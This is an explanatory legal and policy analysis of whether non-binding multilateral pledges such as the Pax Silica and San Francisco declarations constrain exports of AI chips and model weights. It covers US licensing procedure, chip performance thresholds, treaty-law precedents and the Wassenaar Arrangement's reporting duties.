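# The enforceability of non-binding multilateral pledges on AI chip and model-weight exports

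## Export licences, AI chips and non-binding pledges

An export control is a law that forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without their government's permission. This permission is called an export licence, and the ministry or agency that grants it is the licensing authority. Most of the items at stake are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, the processor that runs a customer-service chatbot can also run simulations for a weapons laboratory. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) gives three practical aims behind US controls since the Second World War: to keep certain foreigners from acquiring an item, to keep certain sellers from supplying it, and to signal disapproval of something a foreign state has done.

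Export controls work badly when one country applies them alone, because the buyer turns to a supplier elsewhere and the country that refused only loses the sale. For this reason, as Casey recounts, the US Congress had by 1969 begun to require presidents to coordinate with allies wherever a controlled item was available from other sources. Much of this coordination takes the form of pledges, which are commitments between states that are not intended to be legally binding. Recent examples are the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, in which governments promise to keep advanced AI technology from hostile actors. Each state still decides alone whether to license an export, a power usually called national discretion, so the value of a pledge depends on how each state's licensing authority handles individual companies' applications.

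### Whether a shipment needs a licence

Suppose a US company takes an order from a data-centre operator in China for 125 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, a type of chip for training and running AI models. The company first checks the US list of items that need an export licence, called the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains it. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). A company unsure how to classify its product may ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

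Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set the current form of the chip controls, requires a licence for servers in entry 4A090 going to three groups of countries, including China. It exempts countries that are also in either of two groups of close partners.

An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item. It can apply even when the control list and the destination alone would allow the shipment. The same server may therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another in the same city, so exporters put a lot of effort into finding out who their customers are and who owns them.

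### How total processing performance measures a chip

An H100 is on the list because of its computing power. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, in CSET's *A Growing Yard*, checked over 900 AI chip products against the three criteria that BIS uses: total performance, performance density (roughly, performance for each unit of chip area) and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the first of these. BIS introduced it in 2023 after exporters complained that they could not work out the previous measure, which depended on an unclear notion of an "operation". The formula is:

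TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of long runs of them. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that 2 × MacTOPS may therefore match the figure in TOPS or FLOPS on the maker's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

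The datasheet holds one trap. NVIDIA lists the H100 in its SXM version at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 for 16-bit numbers, each with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of the university's computing cluster, explains that the values without it are half as large. TPP leaves sparsity out. So:

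| Number format | Published rate (with sparsity) | Rate without sparsity | × bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |

Both rows give the same result because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. That result is more than three times the 4,800 at which the data-centre controls begin. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives a lower figure of 7,912, but only because it halves 989, a rate that already excludes sparsity.

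TPP does not account for memory, so two chips with similar TPP can differ in value to a buyer. The newer H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, which, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank), makes it better at running trained models.

### From application to decision

The exporter, rather than the buyer, applies online and becomes the licence holder if BIS agrees. The two governments do not routinely negotiate with each other. The application form requires the total TPP of each item, according to instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations. The total is 8 × 15,832, or 126,656, for one of these servers and about 15.8 million for the whole order.

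What happens next depends heavily on the standard of review. Until January 2026 BIS applied a presumption of denial to such chips for China, a policy of refusing unless the applicant showed strong reason to grant. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, replaced it with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100, at 15,832 and 3,350, fits. To get the easier standard the exporter must certify, among other things:

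- that US customers will face no delay because of the sale;
- that total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within half of what US customers receive;
- that the Chinese operator screens its own users, including remote ones;
- that an independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from every shipment.

The easier standard covers only exports from the United States. If the same company shipped the same servers from a warehouse in another country, the presumption of denial would still apply.

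The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the US export regulations that governs licensing, sets the timetable for licence applications. BIS has nine days to approve an application, return it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, whose departments may review any application. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a statutory and regulatory basis, and one that does not respond in time is treated as having no objection.

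When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. BIS must resolve the application or have it referred to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on several steps. One is a check on the buyer abroad, and BIS takes into account any obstruction by the host government. Others include asking the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the items, and consulting other governments where "a relevant bilateral arrangement or multilateral regime" makes consultation a precondition for approval.

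BIS can then do one of several things:

**Grant.** A licence for goods fixes a quantity and a dollar value, names the parties and the end use, and generally lasts four years.

BIS may attach conditions to an export licence, such as requiring reports from the buyer. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing to whoever has to meet them.

To refuse a licence, BIS first sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny. The letter gives the reasons, so far as national security permits, and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal.

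BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. If the servers are already at sea, it may order them returned or unloaded at any port of call.

That last power is broad. Even with a signed contract, a valid licence and half the order delivered, the exporter in this example could suddenly lose the right to ship the rest.

### After the servers arrive

US controls still apply after delivery. If the Chinese operator sends the servers on to a third country, that re-export can need its own US licence, as can a transfer to a new user inside China. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also cover foreign-made goods produced with US technology. This rule is important for AI chips because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the H100.

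End-use controls can also apply long after chips have lawfully arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a data centre abroad to have a licence once it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

### Model weights as an item

The AI pledges concern both chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them using a very large amount of data until the model gives useful answers. The developer then saves the numbers as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, which accounts for most of the expense. Llama 2 70B, an older model from Meta, has 70 billion of these numbers. At two bytes each, they take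 up about 140 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

Export law has long covered things without physical form. The US control list has entries for software and for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or make a product, and sending either abroad electronically is an export. Model weights fit this scheme fairly easily. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS never enforced the rule that contained the entry, and the November 2026 rule removes it, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. Export law can therefore cover model weights, but whether it does depends on what a government puts on its control list.

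Licensing works less well for files than for servers. A US licence for goods limits the quantity exported, but a licence for software or technology does not, because the recipient of one copy can make many more.

### Treaties, pledges and national rules

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. If a state breaks one, the other parties are entitled to demand that it stop and repair the harm, even if no court has jurisdiction over the dispute. A pledge gives them no such right, however firm its wording or senior its signatories. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which dozens of states agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use items, is non-binding in this way. Casey observes that compliance with its lists is voluntary.

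National rules bind exporters. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to keep a control list and require licences. A company that ships without a required licence risks civil penalties of up to $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog. National rules are also easy to change. The January 2026 rule on chips for China took effect the day it was published, and BIS did not have to invite comments first because the Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

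A pledge therefore does not itself bind our hypothetical exporter. The exporter must comply with the control list, the licensing policy and the terms of its licence, and a pledge affects it only if the government writes the promise into one of these or considers it when making licensing decisions.

### Three meanings of "enforceable"

Critics often call such pledges unenforceable, which can mean three different things. Suppose the United States and a partner have pledged to keep advanced chips from operators with military ties, but BIS licenses the 125 servers to an operator that the partner believes has such ties.

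Under international law, whether the partner can claim a breach depends on whether the two states made a treaty or a pledge. If they made a pledge, the partner can protest or stop cooperating, but it cannot claim that the United States has broken a legal obligation.

National law determines whether a court can overturn the licence. The appeal in the US licensing regulations does not apply here, because it is for applicants whom BIS has refused, and in this case BIS granted the licence. A third party would have to persuade a judge that they have the right to sue and that the licence violates a rule the court can apply. The pledge would count only to the extent that national law gave it weight, which varies by country.

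Whether the pledge changes what the licensing authority does is a question of fact, and the answer may be yes even when the answer to both of the other questions is no. As a small example, the 90-day clock stops for consultations that an "arrangement" or a "regime" requires. Neither word is confined to treaties, so a non-binding commitment can alter how BIS handles an application. It need not alter the result, because BIS may consult and still grant the licence.

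Evidence on how officials weigh a pledge against the export rules is the hardest to get, because outsiders can read both but seldom see the licensing files. When a commenter on the chip controls asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to release full data on approvals, refusals and pending cases, the Bureau replied that, with limited exceptions, the law requires it to withhold certain categories of this information unless release is in the national interest.

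## What the AI pledges say and whether international law makes them binding

The two main AI pledges come from Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first members signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, and ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Each declaration is a page or two long. Whether one signatory can accuse another of breaking international law over a chip sale depends on what the governments promised in these texts and whether they meant those promises to be legally binding.

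### Who has signed

According to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a US technology think tank, seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Sweden signed on 17 March 2026, according to its government's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026). In May, the Government of Norway's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) counted 14 countries, including Norway. The Netherlands signed in June, according to its government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). The European Commission also signed that month on behalf of the whole EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories, and 35 for a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement.

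Accounts disagree about which countries originally signed the Pax Silica Declaration. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, which reprints the declaration, lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the original signatories. *Pax Silica*, from the South Korean public broadcaster KBS World, reports that both attended the summit without signing. The Netherlands signed six months later, which supports this account. Such mistakes are less likely with a multilateral treaty, which normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original and records who has joined. The Pax Silica Declaration does not appoint one.

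Far fewer governments have signed the second text. Tulsa Today, a local news site that published the announcement and the full declaration, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission are not on the list. India, Qatar and the Emirates also joined Pax Silica after its launch, so late entry does not explain these absences.

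The Netherlands' absence from the ten matters most for export controls. The Dutch company ASML dominates the production of chipmaking machines, so the Dutch licensing authority controls exports that none of the ten can easily replace. Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the H100, is also absent.

### The wording of the Pax Silica Declaration

Almost every sentence of the declaration begins with "we" and a verb of attitude. The signatories "recognize" the importance of supply chains and of AI, "believe" in private enterprise, "encourage" partnerships, "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and "understand the importance" of acting against unfair trade practices. When they describe their own future conduct, they "intend", "seek" or "endeavor". The declaration never uses the usual treaty verbs "shall", "agree" and "undertake". It comes closest to a firm promise when the signatories say they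 "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This promise to share technology would not help a government that wanted a partner to withhold some.

Only one sentence deals directly with keeping technology from anyone. The signatories acknowledge the importance of coordinating "the enforcement of our respective policies" so that outsiders do not gain undue access to sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, or a hold over them. The word "respective" implies that each government keeps its own policy and that the governments coordinate on enforcement, not content. If US policy is to license the 125 servers of the earlier example to a Chinese operator, a partner that helps enforce that policy helps check the licence conditions. The sentence gives the partner no reason to say that the policy should have been stricter.

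Two versions of the *Pax Silica Declaration* are in circulation. The one NE Global reprinted in December 2025 is noticeably firmer than the one in the Lithuanian government's summer 2026 file on joining.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Text in the Lithuanian file |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
| Enforcement of policies | "coordinating" it | "cooperation" on it |
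| Whose access is undue | that of "countries or entities of concern" | no one specified |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed" | no qualifier |
| Non-market practices | those of "third countries" | no country specified |
| Networks to build | "only trusted" ones, free from control by countries or entities of concern | "trusted" ones |

The later text also drops a paragraph crediting President Trump with the idea. It omits the phrase "countries or entities of concern" too, which matters more for exports. No list accompanied the phrase, but it made clear that the declaration was about certain buyers. Without it, a government that objects to a partner's customer can no longer point to any class of buyer in the text.

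The softer wording may now be standard, even for the founders. In the San Francisco Declaration, the ten signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing their respective policies "as stated in the Pax Silica Declaration". They repeat the phrase in the Lithuanian file, which has "cooperation" where the December text had "coordinating". They also refer to "excessive" dependencies.

### The wording of the San Francisco Declaration

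The second declaration looks more like a legal document than the first. It opens with "We, the undersigned participants", followed by clauses beginning "Recognizing", "Convinced" and "Mindful", and then "Do hereby declare". In a treaty, those clauses would form the preamble and the duties would follow. Here the signatories declare only a "common understanding" that protecting certain things is essential to their economic security, and affirm that safeguarding them is "a shared endeavor".

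British and American officials use "participants" instead of the treaty term "parties" in texts that they do not want to be treaties. Published guidance from the US State Department recommends this and also advises avoiding "shall" and "agree".

The second declaration adds a definition of sensitive technologies. It covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and meet either of two conditions. The first is that their theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. The second is that their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security.

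The definition could cover the 125 servers, which are goods with computing power plausibly of military use. If BIS has licensed the sale, however, the transfer is neither illicit nor unauthorised. Only "acquisition by hostile actors" could still apply, since a hostile buyer can acquire something legally. The declaration does not define a hostile actor, so the United States and its partner may each reach their own view of the Chinese operator. Even if they agreed that the operator was hostile and the servers sensitive, no duty would follow, because the definition only describes what is worth protecting and the signatories have not promised to refuse a licence for it.

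The definition also covers model weights, though it is debatable whether they count as "software" or "knowledge". Most people would call a file of weights software, although it is not strictly a program, because a separate program has to run it. BIS classed weights as technology in its short-lived entry 4E091, which suggests "knowledge". The choice makes no difference, because the definition lists both words and attaches no consequence to either. The first declaration also supports including weights, because it treats "frontier foundation models" as part of the technology supply chain. A developer that publishes its own weights is a harder case, because publication is not theft and is hard to call unauthorised unless some government requires permission for it.

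The declaration refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, and a footnote explains that for "some participants" the term refers to artificial intelligence. It does not say what the term means for the others. Superintelligence ordinarily means a system far beyond human ability, so a signatory could argue that the declaration does not cover today's chips and models. No government has a political reason to make this argument, but a treaty drafter would have removed the ambiguity.

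The most concrete item is in the opening clauses, where the signatories are "resolved to establish working groups". The announcement proposes five: on pro-innovation policy, adoption of SI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and SI security and resilience. None has export licensing as its stated subject. VOA (2026), the US government-funded broadcaster, reported that the signatories "will work together" to stop theft and smuggling of AI technology. That is a plausible guess at what the working groups might do, but it is firmer than anything in the declaration.

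### What is missing from both texts

A government that wanted to stop a partner's chip sale would look for certain provisions in vain. Neither declaration has:

- a control list, or a technical threshold such as a TPP figure;
- named destinations or buyers;
- a duty to refuse a licence, or even a presumption of denial;
- a duty to tell partners about applications, approvals or refusals;
- a procedure for settling disputes;
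- clauses on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal.

The lack of a duty to notify may do as much harm in practice as the lack of a duty to refuse. A partner cannot object to an export application it does not know about, and because licensing files are mostly confidential, it may not learn of the sale until the servers arrive. Governments can be more specific without making a treaty, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were in their 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment. In the two declarations, governments therefore chose vague terms as well as a non-binding form.

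### How international law identifies a treaty

A text called a declaration can still be a treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.

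Whether the pledges are binding depends on what "governed by international law" means. The International Law Commission, the UN legal experts who drafted the convention, explained in 1966 that the phrase includes the states' intention to create legal obligations. Since governments rarely write this intention down, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has had to infer it.

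In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué, which said that the International Court of Justice should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then brought the Aegean Sea case alone and relied on the communiqué to show that Turkey had consented. The Court held in 1978 that a communiqué could be a treaty. It looked above all at the actual terms and the circumstances in which the two leaders had drawn them up, and found no commitment to let either side sue without the other. It therefore dismissed the case.

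The terms of the AI declarations and the surrounding circumstances clearly suggest that they are not treaties. The evidence is unusually good for the EU's signature. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026), a March document, refers in its title to negotiating "a non-binding instrument". Seven member states had reservations at that stage, and Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27* reports that the Commission tried to reassure them by passing on US assurances that the text was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations. The Commission later gave EU governments a written statement, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*, that describes the declaration as "not legally binding" and EU participation as "without prejudice" to export controls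 under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use items.

Lithuania reached the same view before deciding whether to sign. In *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis kritinių mineralų ir retųjų žemės elementų* (2026), the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs advised the cabinet that the declaration is not a treaty and would create no rights or obligations under international or national law. This fits Lithuania's general practice. In the Council of Europe's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024), it listed declarations among the texts it understands as non-binding.

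These documents concern the first declaration and contain more evidence about Europe than about countries such as India or Japan. But the United States wrote the invitation, and it is unlikely to have offered the European Union and Japan different legal statuses in the same text.

### The case that comes closest to making them binding

An argument that the declarations are treaties would start with Qatar v. Bahrain. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The minutes gave Saudi Arabia until May 1991 to find a solution, after which the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. When Qatar filed its case, Bahrain's foreign minister said he had taken the minutes for a political understanding and had never intended to sign anything legally binding.

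In 1994 the Court rejected the Bahraini minister's argument that he had meant to sign only a political statement. The ministers had signed a text recording commitments that their governments had accepted, and the Court saw no need to ask what either had privately intended. So a government that signs what amounts to a list of obligations cannot later escape them by saying that it meant only a political statement. Ministers, or officials they sent, have signed both AI declarations, and the announcement of the second describes participants as "committing to protect" their technology together. A court could disregard the Commission's reassurances to member states as the Court disregarded the Bahraini minister's argument.

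The pledges probably would not be binding, for two reasons. Bahrain's minister relied on a private intention that emerged after the dispute had begun, whereas the Commission stated its view before signing and was repeating what the other side had told it. The larger difference is in the texts. The Doha minutes set out for each state what could happen and when, so the Court could identify a commitment in them. Nobody could identify one in a "shared commitment to advance mutual prosperity". The San Francisco signatories have clearly resolved only to set up working groups. If a court found an obligation there, a government would breach it by failing to set up the groups, but could still license whatever chips it liked.

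A later decision suggests that even firmer wording may not make a pledge binding. In 2002 China and the ten states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, in which they "undertake" to resolve disputes by peaceful means, a word the AI declarations do not contain. When the Philippines took China to arbitration, China argued that the undertaking was a binding promise to negotiate and that it excluded arbitration. The tribunal disagreed in 2015, finding from the wording, the drafting history and the states' later conduct that they had not meant the declaration to be legally binding.

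### Promises by a single state

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests over the Pacific. During 1974 the French president and ministers announced publicly that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements bound France, even though nobody had formally accepted them or given anything in return. It based this ruling on good faith, since other states may take such a declaration seriously and rely on it.

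The Court also required that the state intend to be bound, and said that courts should read a statement narrowly if it would limit the state's freedom of action. The French statements met the test because France named a specific activity and said that the activity would end. A comparable statement about chips might be a US president's public promise that the United States will never license H200s for China. No government has made a comparable promise about its own licences in the declarations.

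There is a further obstacle for texts that several governments sign together. In a 1986 border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, judges of the same Court held that Mali's president had not bound his country by telling a journalist that it would accept a mediation commission's findings. They noted that the two states could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. The Pax Silica governments had the same option, since they were already negotiating a common text and could have made it a treaty.

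### Estoppel, expectations and good faith

Estoppel is the best remaining argument that the pledges create some kind of duty. It stops a state from going back on a clear statement if another state has relied on it and would suffer from the reversal, even if the original statement was not legally binding. In the 2015 Chagos Archipelago arbitration between Mauritius and the United Kingdom, the tribunal said estoppel deals with the grey area in which a promise's legal intent was ambiguous but somebody had relied on it. The tribunal used this reasoning to hold the United Kingdom to assurances from 1965, including those about fishing rights and the eventual return of the islands.

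Suppose Japan, having signed both declarations, refuses one of its companies a licence to supply a Chinese chipmaker. BIS then allows a US competitor to make the same sale. This satisfies much of the test, because Japan relied on the declarations, its company lost the business, and the US company gained it.

The argument fails at the start, however, because Japan would have to show a clear US statement that it was entitled to rely on, and the United States never said that it would refuse such a sale. It said that it would cooperate on enforcing its own policy, which was to allow the sale. By contrast, the British assurances about Chagos were specific, and the United Kingdom repeated them over decades. Japan would also struggle to show that it was entitled to treat the text as firm, because the text's main sponsor was reportedly telling the Europeans that it was not legally binding.

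An estoppel claim would be much more likely to succeed if it rested on an assurance given later and in private. If an authorized US official told the Japanese government in a working group that BIS would refuse all sales to a named Chinese company, and Japan then blocked its own supplier, Japan could point to a definite statement and the resulting loss. The declarations matter to such a claim mainly because they create the meetings where officials could give these assurances.

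If Japan relied on the expectations that the declarations had raised, its argument would resemble one that the Court rejected when Bolivia made it against Chile. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in the nineteenth century, and it pointed to decades of notes, joint statements and speeches in which Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate about access to the sea. In 2018 the Court held by twelve votes to three that Chile had no obligation to negotiate. Bolivia's estoppel argument failed because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position in reliance on Chile's statements. The Court observed that arbitrators use the idea of expectations in disputes between foreign investors and host states, under treaties that promise investors fair treatment. It found no general rule that one state's expectations create a duty for another.

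Bolivia also argued that the statements together created an obligation even if none did so alone. The Court rejected this argument because combining statements that individually created no obligation did not create one. By the same reasoning, a second or third non-binding AI declaration would not make the first binding.

The clearest recorded expectation about Pax Silica concerns access to chips. The Commission told EU governments that it was joining on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed the EU's access to advanced semiconductors. It planned to ask the United States to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. If the United States confirmed this in specific terms and European companies built data centres in reliance on it, the EU would have the beginnings of an estoppel claim against a refusal to export. Without that confirmation, the EU's expectation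 would fail as Bolivia's did.

The duty of good faith does not make the pledges binding either. Under article 26, it governs how a state performs a treaty that already binds it. The International Court of Justice held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist.

Pledges still have some legal relevance. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, argued in 1977 that a state which joins a non-binding agreement can no longer dismiss its partners' questions on the subject as interference in its internal affairs. On this view, a San Francisco signatory may properly ask another to explain a chip licence, though the other need not give a satisfactory answer.

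### The International Law Commission's current work

Governments use non-binding agreements so often that the International Law Commission took up the subject in 2023 and appointed the French jurist Mathias Forteau as its special rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports. Much of the early debate was about the name, because some lawyers use "agreement" only for treaties. Forteau's plan covers how to tell a non-binding agreement from a treaty and what legal effects, if any, it can have. The work is meant to produce draft conclusions, which would guide governments and judges but not bind them.

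The AI declarations are not treaties under any sensible set of criteria, so the more interesting question is whether they have legal effects. If states came to accept that a pledge creates even a modest duty, such as consulting a partner before departing from it, the San Francisco text would become more useful to a government that objected to a sale. Many governments would resist this, because freedom from such duties is a large part of the appeal of pledges.

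### How governments and critics read the declarations

The State Department says the San Francisco Declaration turns shared principles into "a working partnership", with a common baseline and a way to act on it. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, described the signing as a move from shared goals to practical cooperation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Neither statement amounts to a claim that the declaration is legally binding, and both depend on work the working groups have yet to do.

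Partners had notice from the first week that the United States did not read the Pax Silica declaration as ruling out sales of advanced chips to China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presented it at a briefing where he also defended those sales. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports his argument that winning in AI takes wide distribution of US technology as well as the best innovation. He added that the State Department takes part in the review of every advanced chip licence, including those for Nvidia's H200.

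Outside analysts mostly agree that the pledges are not legally binding. Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, from an Italian outlet, calls Pax Silica a declaration of intent and not a binding treaty. The Government of Sweden's *Sweden and United States agree bilateral technology cooperation* (2026) similarly describes a separate bilateral deal as a political declaration of intent with no legal or financial commitments.

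European critics have worried that the declaration will have too much effect. France framed it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), and several governments asked whether it would limit the EU's freedom over export controls. Critics quoted or summarised in The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* see the EU as locking itself into an export-control regime defined by the United States.

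This misreads the text, as the Commission's carve-out for Regulation 2021/821 shows, but it is more plausible as a prediction. Europe buys its most advanced AI chips largely from American designers, and under its trade deal with Washington it is due to buy at least $40 billion worth. A government in that position may follow US export policy for fear of losing supply, largely regardless of the declaration's legal status.

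China has objected on political grounds. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was announced, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity, VOA reported. She said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups. The State Department had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it was not meant to isolate any one country, and the softer version of the first declaration, which drops the phrase "countries of concern", fits that statement better. Mao objected to the group's existence, so neither softer wording nor an assurance that members are legally free to sell would address her complaint.

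## How the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls without binding its members

The Wassenaar Arrangement is non-binding, like the AI declarations, but it has a control list and a duty to tell partners about refused licences, which they lack. Governments have run it for thirty years, so it is the best evidence of how much a pledge on dual-use exports can achieve.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, a Cold War committee in which the United States and its allies agreed what to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was informal too, but a member needed the others' consent to sell an embargoed item. Its members dissolved it in 1994 and two years later set up the looser Wassenaar Arrangement with several former opponents, including Russia. The arrangement had 33 founding states, according to the *General Debate Statement* (2026) by György Molnár, who heads its secretariat. China is not a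 member, though Casey notes that the arrangement is open to almost any state and, unlike CoCom, does not target particular countries.

### How an item gets onto the list

A change to the list starts as a proposal from one member. Specialists from the member governments examine it in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands was due to chair from January 2025, according to a plenary statement by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2024). Much of the argument is about numerical thresholds, because one set slightly too low can bring an ordinary commercial product under control. Proposals that pass this review go to the plenary, a meeting of all the members usually held in Vienna in December.

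The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires consensus for every decision, so a single objection can block a proposal. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-profit NTI, says that members no longer have the veto over list changes that they had in CoCom. This seems to contradict the founding text. The veto that members gave up was over each other's sales.

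Once the plenary adds an item to the control list, members "will control" it, but they do not have to refuse anyone a licence. Decisions on transfers remain "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and members carry out all other measures "on the basis of national discretion". In a footnote to the 2002 version of the text, France, Russia and Ukraine reserved their position even on the list, saying they regard it as a reference list to help them choose which dual-use goods to control.

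Governments must then copy the list into national law. The United Kingdom does this by amending its export legislation. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry that comes from an international regime with a code, such as W for Wassenaar. In the EU, the Commission replaces Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, the list that applies in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two months. Norway is outside the EU but copies the EU list into its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

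Wassenaar changes are slow to reach national and EU control lists. The EU list that took effect on 15 November 2025 incorporated the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). For more than eleven months, a company in a country that had updated its list sooner could need a licence to export something that an EU competitor could export without one.

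### What members tell each other

When a government refuses a licence, it sends the other members a denial notice. How much the notice contains depends on where the item sits on the list. Most items are on a basic list. An annex picks out sensitive items, and a subset of these are "very sensitive". The reporting duties are:

| Event | Basic items | Sensitive and very sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
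| Refusal | Totals, twice a year | Individual notice, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 |
| Is the buyer named? | No | Yes |
| Approval | No report | Totals by destination, twice a year |
| Approval of a sale that another member refused | No report | Notice to all members, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 |

The last duty covers "essentially identical" transactions that another member refused in the previous three years. The founding text does not define the phrase, but it states that one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales.

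Suppose Japan refuses on 1 March to license a sensitive instrument for a laboratory in China. It has until 30 April to send the denial notice. If the Dutch licensing authority approves an identical sale in early April, it may not know that Japan refused. If it approves the sale on 15 May, it will know about the refusal, but it has until 14 July to report its approval. By then the laboratory could be using the instrument, and Japan could do nothing more than complain.

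If Japan refused to license the export of a basic item to a laboratory and the Netherlands then approved the sale, Japan might never find out. Japan's own report would give the destination, the number of licences refused and the reasons, but not the laboratory's name, so a Dutch official could not tell whether Japan had already refused the same sale. Members may ask each other about specific transfers through diplomatic channels, but someone must first suspect that a transfer is worth asking about.

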